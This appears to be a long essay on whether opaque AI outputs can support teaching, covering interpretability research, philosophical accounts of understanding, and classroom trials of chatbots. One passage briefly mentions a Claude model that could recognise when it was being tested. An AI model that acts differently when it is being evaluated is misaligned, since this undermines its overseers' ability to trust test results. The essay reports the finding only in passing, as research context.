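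Cammarata reports preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B. The audits counted each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. About 90 per cent of the neurons had one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable. Many neurons that appear to mix several jobs turn out to have extended an original one. For example, one neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy" and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters in sequence.

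Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the 90 per cent figure depends on how strong an activation has to be to count and on what someone regards as one job. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises a second article that Goodfire has since published. In that article, removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations in one type of model increased its prediction error by only 2.9 per cent, and automatically written descriptions of neurons helped to predict when the neurons would be active.

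According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University regards the essay as little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the leading models' inner workings, and that the essay gives people outside the field an unrealistic impression of it. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture much. Cammarata accepts that some readers have taken the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

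Cammarata's 90 per cent and Hilton's 0.01 per cent can both be correct because they measure different things. Cammarata's figure is the share of neurons with a recognisable job, while Hilton's is an estimate of how much of a model's working anyone can explain. Hilton's estimate could be correct even if every neuron had a clear name. All six components of the small network above have a clear description, but a reader cannot tell from the descriptions alone that *v*₂ and *v*₃ cancel each other, because that depends on how the network combines them.

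Finding which neurons are active while a model explains the seasons does not show how it reached its answer. A researcher might find one neuron each for the tilt of Earth's axis, sunlight and distance from the Sun. The model might have worked from the tilt to the height of the Sun and then to the warmth of the ground, or it might have recalled a familiar sentence while all three neurons responded to the topic. Telling these apart takes experiments on the connections between neurons. There are also many neurons to connect. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million, so even the 2 per cent that nobody understands would come to more than 30,000.

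If Cammarata is right, researchers will have better starting points for such experiments and may not need to train a second network to find them. That would be real progress on the practical limits, but the problems of competing circuits and intractable searches would remain. The blogger testingthewaters sensibly suggests testing whether descriptions of neurons predict what a model does with unfamiliar material, such as gibberish or prompts designed to defeat its safety training, better than a person could by reading the prompt alone.

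### Google DeepMind's change of priorities

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had already given up on explaining whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that directly matter for the safety of advanced AI. The team now measures progress by checking whether its methods work on proxy tasks, which are tests on today's models that stand in for a later goal.

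*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), a talk, gives as one reason for the pivot Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model that could recognise when someone was testing it. In that work, a simple push on the model's activations worked better than more complex methods. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda said that the most ambitious version of interpretability was probably dead and that he saw no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what models are thinking.

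Anthropic's Jacobian lens involves a related trade-off, since it is faster than attribution graphs but does not show how the model computes its values. A practical approach also corrected the web agent's mistakes fairly well without providing an explanation. Barez and colleagues list the ambitious and pragmatic approaches as separate directions for the field and warn that a partial or mistaken understanding of a model can give people false confidence in it.

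One reader questioned the change in a comment under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety. The reader argued that nobody can say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would change, especially before they had them. This is a fair reason for some researchers to keep trying, but a school that has to decide this year whether to use a chatbot can't count on anyone being able to explain the chatbot's answers in full.

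### Why a complete trace would not be a justification

Suppose researchers could list every step behind a model's answer in terms anyone could follow. The list would show that the model produced the sentence *p* because of steps 1 to *n*, but not that *p* is true. To know that *p* is true, someone would also have to know that steps of this kind lead to true sentences, and the list does not contain that information.

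Suppose one copy of a network is trained on medical books from 1975 and another on medical books from 2005, and a student asks both what causes most stomach ulcers. Each network identifies the question, retrieves the cause its books give most often and puts it into a sentence. The two traces could match at every step except the answer, which is acid and stress in one and a bacterium in the other. Both traces would be complete and correct descriptions of what the networks did. To find out which answer is true, the student would have to look at the trials in which antibiotics kept ulcers from coming back.

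A more complete trace, going back through the training texts to those trials, would lead the student to good evidence, as a citation does. The support for the claim would still come from what happened to the patients, and the student could find the trials in a medical library without the trace.

Calculations seem to be an exception, but the arithmetic justifies the answer whether or not a model performed it. The Jacobian lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 inside a model that was working out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. That trace contained everything a pupil needs to justify the answer, because 4 + 17 is 21, twice 21 is 42, and 7 more makes 49. If the model had reached 49 by a lucky mistake, a faithful trace would record the mistake, and 49 would still be correct.

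A trace of a model's reasoning can directly confirm only claims about the model itself, such as a chatbot's statement that it used a calculator, and not claims about Earth's axis, ulcers or the Battle of Hastings. So even if interpretability research one day let anyone trace a model's reasoning, making premise 1 of the objection false, pupils would still need grounds for believing what the model told them about such subjects.

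### What a trace can add

A trace can still change how much it is reasonable to rely on a model, especially for questions that nobody has checked. Suppose a small model gets twenty sums right. The answers alone don't show whether it memorised them or can add. Assume it will get 30 per cent of new sums right if it memorised the answers and 99 per cent if it can add. Someone who thinks the two equally likely should expect it to get about 64 per cent right. A reliable trace that shows the model adding raises that expectation to 99 per cent, and one that shows it recalling stored answers lowers it to 30.

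For much of what schools teach, it is fine for a model to recall the answer. Nobody can calculate the date of the Battle of Hastings, and history teachers recall it too. Whether a model recalls or calculates its answer matters when a pupil expects a method to carry over to new cases, as in mathematics or physics.

A trace can also expose a shortcut, a method that gives right answers for a reason unconnected with the subject. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues examined networks that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays. The networks often did worse on X-rays from hospitals that had not supplied the training images. They could also identify an image's hospital system almost perfectly, and pneumonia was much more common in one system's patients than in another's. Recognising the hospital therefore helped them guess the diagnosis. Tests on images from the training hospitals would have made such a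 network look better than it was. A trace would have revealed the shortcut if it ran through the hospital's markings instead of the lungs.

A school could have the same problem with a model that marks essays. Its marks might agree closely with a teacher's because the good essays in the sample were also long. If a trace showed that word count largely determined the mark, the teacher could test this by adding three paragraphs of padding to a weak essay and seeing whether the mark goes up.

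## From correct answers to understanding: what pupils learn

A model that marks essays by their length can give the same marks as a teacher without responding to anything that makes an essay good. Pupils can do something similar when they write "because Earth's axis is tilted" in a test with no idea what the tilt has to do with summer. Premise 3 of the objection is that teaching stabilised knowledge means passing it on as knowledge. These pupils may meet that standard if they learned the sentence from a reliable book. Most teachers also want pupils to understand the answer, and it is less obvious that an opaque output can provide that understanding.

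### The road to Larissa

In the *Meno*, a dialogue from the early fourth century BC, Plato asks what knowledge adds to a correct opinion. Socrates imagines a man who has never been to the town of Larissa but has a correct opinion about which road leads there. This man will guide travellers as well as someone who knows the way. Meno then wonders why people value knowledge more than correct opinion.

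Socrates answers by comparing true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, a legendary sculptor whose figures ran away unless someone tied them down. True opinions are useful while we hold them, he says, but we tend to lose them until we work out why they are true. A pupil who has only memorised the sentence about the tilt may drop it when a friend insists that summer comes when Earth is nearest the Sun. Knowing that Australia has its summer in January, during the northern winter, would give the pupil a reason to keep it.

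Knowledge must add more than stability, because stubborn people hold on to opinions for no reason. Some scholars think what Plato describes is closer to understanding than to what philosophers now call knowledge.

The philosopher Alison Hills treats understanding as a set of abilities. According to *Understanding Why* (2016), someone who understands that *p* is true because of *q* can follow an explanation of why *p*, give one in their own words, infer *p* from *q*, and give *q* as the reason for *p*. They can also make the inference and give the reason in a similar case, with a different *p* and *q*.

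Questions about similar cases are the hardest to answer without understanding. A teacher might ask a pupil what the seasons would be like at 45 degrees north if Earth's axis were tilted by only 10 degrees. The noon Sun would be 90 − 45 + 10 = 55 degrees high at the June solstice and 90 − 45 − 10 = 35 degrees high at the December solstice. Level ground would receive about 1.4 times as much midday light in June as in December, compared with about 2.5 times on the real Earth, so the seasons would be milder. A pupil who has memorised "23.4 degrees" can't work this out from the number alone.

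Duncan Pritchard describes a case in which someone knows why something happened but still doesn't understand it. A house burns down, and a parent tells a small child that faulty wiring caused the fire. The child now knows why the house burned down, but has no idea how wiring could start a fire. Paulina Sliwa, who holds that understanding is a kind of knowledge, would say that the child just doesn't know enough. On that view, someone could supply the missing knowledge by telling the child that a current heats a wire and that a hot wire can set wood alight.

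### Whether anyone can pass on understanding by telling

The *Meno* also contains a lesson, in which Socrates draws a square with sides of 2 feet and asks an enslaved boy who has never studied geometry for the side of a square with twice the area, 8 square feet. The boy suggests 4 feet, which gives an area of 16, and then 3 feet, which gives 9. Socrates puts four of the original squares together and draws a diagonal across each, so that the diagonals enclose a tilted square. Each diagonal cuts its square in half, so the tilted square contains four halves of 2 square feet each, which add up to 8. The side the boy needs is therefore the diagonal of the original square.

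Socrates drew the diagonals himself and asked leading questions, so his claim to have taught the boy nothing is hard to accept. But the boy had to see for himself that each diagonal halves a square. Socrates adds that the boy's new opinions are still like a dream, and that the boy will have knowledge once someone has asked him the same things many times in many ways.

In a short dialogue from 1895, Lewis Carroll gave a reason why learners must make inferences themselves, however many true sentences they are given. A tortoise accepts two premises but not the conclusion that follows from them. Achilles asks it to accept a further premise, that if the first two are true then so is the conclusion. The tortoise agrees, but still doesn't draw the conclusion. Achilles can go on adding premises forever, and the tortoise will still have to make the inference itself.

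This limit applies to teachers and textbooks as much as to chatbots. It is less severe than it sounds, because some steps take almost no effort. Kenneth Boyd argued in 2017 that people can pass on easy understanding by telling. If a neighbour explains that the road is closed because a tree fell across it, the listener already knows how trees block roads and understands at once. Understanding the seasons takes more work, because a pupil has to connect the Earth's tilt with the height of the Sun, and the Sun's height with the warmth of the ground.

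Jacques Rancière, whose ideas *The Mechanical Yes-Man* applies to AI, made the more radical claim that explaining can itself make people passive, because it teaches them that they can't understand without an explainer. His hero was Joseph Jacotot, a French teacher who had to teach Dutch-speaking students in 1818 without knowing any Dutch. Jacotot gave them a French novel with a Dutch translation and left them to work out the French, and they learned to write it well. He went on to teach subjects he didn't know, such as the piano.

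If Rancière is right, a chatbot that explains everything on request is a worse teacher than one that explains nothing. But Jacotot's students were willing adults with a good translation in front of them, so their experience is weak evidence about twelve-year-olds. It is still evidence against the idea that pupils can learn only what their teacher knows.

### A proof that is too long to understand

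If several programs checked a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians could know that the hypothesis is true. That knowledge would be useful because many theorems in number theory begin with the words "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and mathematicians could drop the condition. Like the guide to Larissa, they would arrive at the right place. But someone who knew only that the proof had passed the checks couldn't explain why the hypothesis is true or adapt the argument to a related problem.

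The American mathematician William Thurston thought that such a person lacks the understanding that mathematics is meant to provide. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), he argued that mathematicians' task is to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only part of it. He thought the controversy over the computer proof of the four-colour theorem reflected "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof" and had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true.

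Thurston had learned this from his own career. As a young man he quickly proved a series of major theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and other mathematicians began to leave the field. His papers contained results but little of the way of thinking behind them. When he later worked on the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into teaching others to think as he did, though this left him less time to prove theorems.

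Even on Thurston's view, the long proof has some value, since people may yet extract ideas from it. However, his view weakens the link between traceability and good teaching. A reader can inspect every line of the Lean code, which is far more than anyone can do with the process behind a chatbot's answer, but that doesn't make the proof as a whole intelligible. A fully traceable model could be just as hard to understand if its trace ran to millions of steps.

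### A proof that fits on the page

Suppose a pupil asks a chatbot why there is no largest prime number, and it gives Euclid's argument. If you multiply together all the primes on any finite list and add 1, dividing the result by any of those primes leaves a remainder of 1, so none of them is a factor. But every whole number above 1 has a prime factor, so no finite list can contain every prime.

The reasons are all on the page, and the pupil can test each step without trusting the chatbot.

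A pupil can read Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes and still misunderstand it. Many people think it shows that multiplying the primes on a list and adding 1 always gives a new prime. This works for 2, 3 and 5, which give 31. But 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 = 30,031, which is 59 × 509. A pupil who has only memorised the proof may think this refutes it, while one who understands it will notice that 59 and 509 are primes missing from the list, which is all the proof establishes. A teacher or a chatbot can ask whether 30,031 refutes the proof, but the question is useful only if the pupil answers it.

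### What pupils learned in the trials

Few good experiments have tested whether pupils learn from chatbots. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues, draws on a collection of 1,686 papers about AI in education, of which only 52 met the reviewers' standard for strong evidence of cause and effect. The latest update added 868 papers. Of these, 201 were randomised trials or used carefully chosen comparison groups, but only 32 of the 868 met the standard. Most of the new studies involved college students, not schoolchildren.

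The best-known trial found both a large gain and a loss. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested AI help with mathematics on nearly 1,000 high-school pupils in Turkey. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes four 90-minute sessions in about fifty classrooms in autumn 2023. One group practised with GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4. A second used GPT Tutor, which was GPT-4 instructed to give hints and withhold the answers, and a third had no AI.

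During practice, GPT Base raised grades by 48 per cent and GPT Tutor by 127 per cent. On a later exam without AI, pupils who had used GPT Base scored 17 per cent lower than those who had never had a chatbot. GPT Tutor largely prevented this loss, but as KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* points out, its users only matched the pupils who had practised on their own.

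Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) reports a more encouraging trial at Harvard. Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues taught 194 physics students one lesson in class and another at home with an AI tutor. Half the students started with the class and half with the AI tutor. The classroom lessons used active learning, in which students work on problems together with an instructor's guidance. Students averaged 4.4 on the test after the AI lesson and 3.6 after the class. Their improvement over their scores beforehand was about twice as large with the AI tutor.

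The comparison was demanding because active learning already works better than a plain lecture. But the instructors had written detailed prompts for every lesson, and students at home could also work at their own pace. The result shows what a carefully prepared tutor can do, but it is a poor guide to how well a chatbot would teach without that preparation.

The British trial by Google and Eedi compared LearnLM supervised by human tutors, human tutors alone, and written hints. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports how often pupils who had got a question wrong succeeded after each kind of help.

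| Outcome | Written hint | Human tutor | Supervised LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake at the second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got any later question on the topic right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question on the next topic right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row comes closest to testing understanding, because pupils had to use what they had learned on new material without help. Pupils taught by LearnLM and a tutor working together did 5.5 percentage points better than those taught by human tutors, but this lead is uncertain, with a plausible range from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. Their 10-point lead over pupils given written hints is much more certain.

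Other trials tested chatbots without such close supervision. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes one with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, teachers used a tutoring feature of Google's Gemini in half of their lessons. Their classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than classes taught as usual, which would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. According to Walker and colleagues, pupils worked in pairs towards goals their teachers had set, and discussed the work in class.

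Walker and colleagues also include a trial by Oreopoulos and colleagues with 6,997 American pupils aged roughly 11 to 14. Some of the pupils practised mathematics with an AI tutor that offered hints and explanations. The tutor slowed them down and produced no overall improvement on a later test.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, tested an ordinary chatbot with no special instructions. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen half could use AI. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, those students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 per cent. A week later the lead was 3.9 points.

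Some of the first gain may come from cheating, because more students with AI access than without it admitted to breaking the rules of that test. Leaving out those who admitted it cuts the gain from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules in the second test, but the gain is less certain. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 7 per cent of the time. Contractor and Reyes also combined 14 earlier studies and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, so their own estimates are not unusual.

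### Who does the work

Students at Harvard and pupils in Sierra Leone did better on tests they took alone, even though no one could trace how the models had produced their explanations. These gains suggest that people can learn from a source whose process is untraceable.

In Turkey, GPT Base and GPT Tutor ran on the same model and were equally opaque, but only GPT Base clearly harmed exam results, so something other than opacity must explain the losses. The obvious difference is that GPT Base gave pupils the answers, and Bastani and colleagues report that pupils used it as a "crutch". Teachers had also contributed guidance to GPT Tutor, so better content may explain part of the difference.

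Contractor and Reyes found a similar pattern by reading their students' conversations with ChatGPT. Of the students who used it, 61 per cent asked for explanations, 9 per cent had it do the work, and most of the rest did both. Those who had it do the work handed in essays rated 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI. A week later, when they wrote unaided, they scored slightly below that group. Students who had asked for explanations kept most of their lead on the knowledge test. This comparison is weak on its own, because the 9 per cent were only six or seven people and had chosen to use AI that way. Better evidence comes from six experiments, including the Turkish one, in which researchers randomly steered learners towards different uses of the same tool. In four of them, steering learners towards doing their own thinking raised later scores.

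A simple model by Contractor and Reyes explains why the same chatbot can help or harm. A student divides effort between research, *r*, and writing, *w*. Both produce knowledge, *K*, and the quality of the essay, *Q*, depends on the writing and on what the student knows:

*K* = *ar* + *bw*

*Q* = *w* + *cK*

The student chooses *r* and *w* by weighing knowledge and essay quality against effort. Suppose, for example, that *a* and *b* are 1, *c* is ½, the student values *K* and *Q* equally, and effort is (*r*² + *w*²)/2. The best choice is then *r* = 1.5 and *w* = 2.5, which gives *K* = 4.

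If AI explains the reading so well that *a* rises to 1.5, the student does more research and *K* rises to about 5.9. If AI writes the essay instead, the student's own effort no longer improves *Q*, so the best choice falls to *r* = 1 and *w* = 1, and *K* falls to 2. With both kinds of help, *K* is 3.25, still less than with no AI.

No term in these equations depends on whether anyone can trace the AI's process. Having a friend write the essay would reduce *K* just as much. Students were losing out in this way long before ChatGPT. In 2010 David Palazzo and colleagues reported on an MIT physics course in which some students copied much of their online homework. Over the semester, those students fell behind on similar exam problems. In a French business-school experiment that Oudeyer describes, students scored 28 per cent higher when they solved a case themselves than when they had to improve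 an answer from ChatGPT or an earlier student. They found ChatGPT's answers especially hard to depart from, so fluent AI answers may make the problem worse.

A good tutor need not withhold answers, because a worked answer can help a student who has already tried the problem, provided that it comes with reasons. Walker and colleagues include an experiment by Cao and colleagues with 199 American college students. Those who received the correct answer and an explanation straight after attempting a task did better on a later test than those who first received encouragement and hints. In another experiment, with 122 high-school students in Belgium and Spain, students performed better with a chatbot that gave its reasoning step by step than with one that gave only the solution. The steps shown on the screen were enough to produce this benefit, whether or not they matched the process inside the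 model.

### What test scores leave out

Objectors can accept all these results and still argue that the tests measured the wrong things. A pupil might answer every question about the seasons correctly but come to believe that an answer should be accepted because the chatbot gave it. That pupil would have lost some trust in reasons that anyone can check, and a test on the seasons would not detect this.

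The habit of asking for reasons may be just as easy to lose. Oudeyer describes a study in which 72 French pupils aged about 13 to 15 used ChatGPT to explain natural phenomena. Seventy-nine per cent of them asked a single question and did not query the answer, and pupils solved only 43 per cent of the exercises. The study suggests that many pupils won't ask a chatbot for reasons unless a teacher expects them to. It can't show that ChatGPT made pupils less curious, because it had no group working from a textbook.

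Lessons can change how much students trust AI. Walker and colleagues summarise a small experiment by Islam and colleagues with 42 American undergraduates. Students who had to answer a question themselves before consulting AI rated it as less credible afterwards than students who could use it freely.

Sparrow and Flenady think the greatest loss would be the teacher's example. Pupils see an adult who cares about getting history or chemistry right, and may come to care about it too. A machine can produce a perfect explanation without showing anyone why it matters. Sparrow and Flenady also argue that people often discover what they think by writing it down, so a student who lets AI choose the words may never find out.

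A trial with teachers gives this worry some support. In spring 2025, Alp Sungu and colleagues gave an AI assistant to some of 193 teachers in Turkey and compared their pupils with the other teachers' pupils. Walker and colleagues report that pupils whose teachers had the assistant became less motivated and less confident, although nobody had told them about the AI. Scores fell among pupils of the weaker teachers, but average exam scores did not change, so a study that measured only the average would have found no harm.

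Teachers in the trial mostly used the assistant to generate materials, which they accepted with few changes. Sungu told FutureEd that the teachers were "using AI as a replacement". This is a problem for anyone who hopes a responsible adult will vouch for a chatbot's output, because a teacher who barely reads a worksheet can't vouch for much of it.

A single session of using AI for writing has shown little sign of harm so far. Contractor and Reyes found that students with AI spent less of their time writing, but graders rated the unaided essays they wrote a week later slightly higher than those of the other students. Years of having AI write their essays could have a different effect. Walker and colleagues found no evidence on whether gains from AI last in the long term, and the follow-up tests that still showed gains took place between three days and a week after the lesson.

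The objection that schools will come to rely on a few companies concerns power more than learning. Oudeyer notes that private firms choose the texts and values that shape their models, and publish too little about either. *The Mechanical Yes-Man* describes a transfer of knowledge from public institutions to commercial platforms. Testing pupils can't settle whether this transfer is acceptable. Tracing a model's process wouldn't settle it either, because a company could let everyone follow its model's reasoning and still decide what the model learns, what it costs and when to withdraw it. A school that keeps its textbooks, or uses a publicly run model, depends less on any one firm.

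Schools could measure some of what the trials left out. Three months after a lesson, a teacher could ask pupils, without access to chatbots, why the seasons change, what would happen on a planet whose axis had no tilt, and how they would convince a friend who thought that summer comes when Earth is nearest the Sun. The last answer would show whether a pupil remembers a reason, such as Australia having summer during the northern winter, or only that the chatbot said so.
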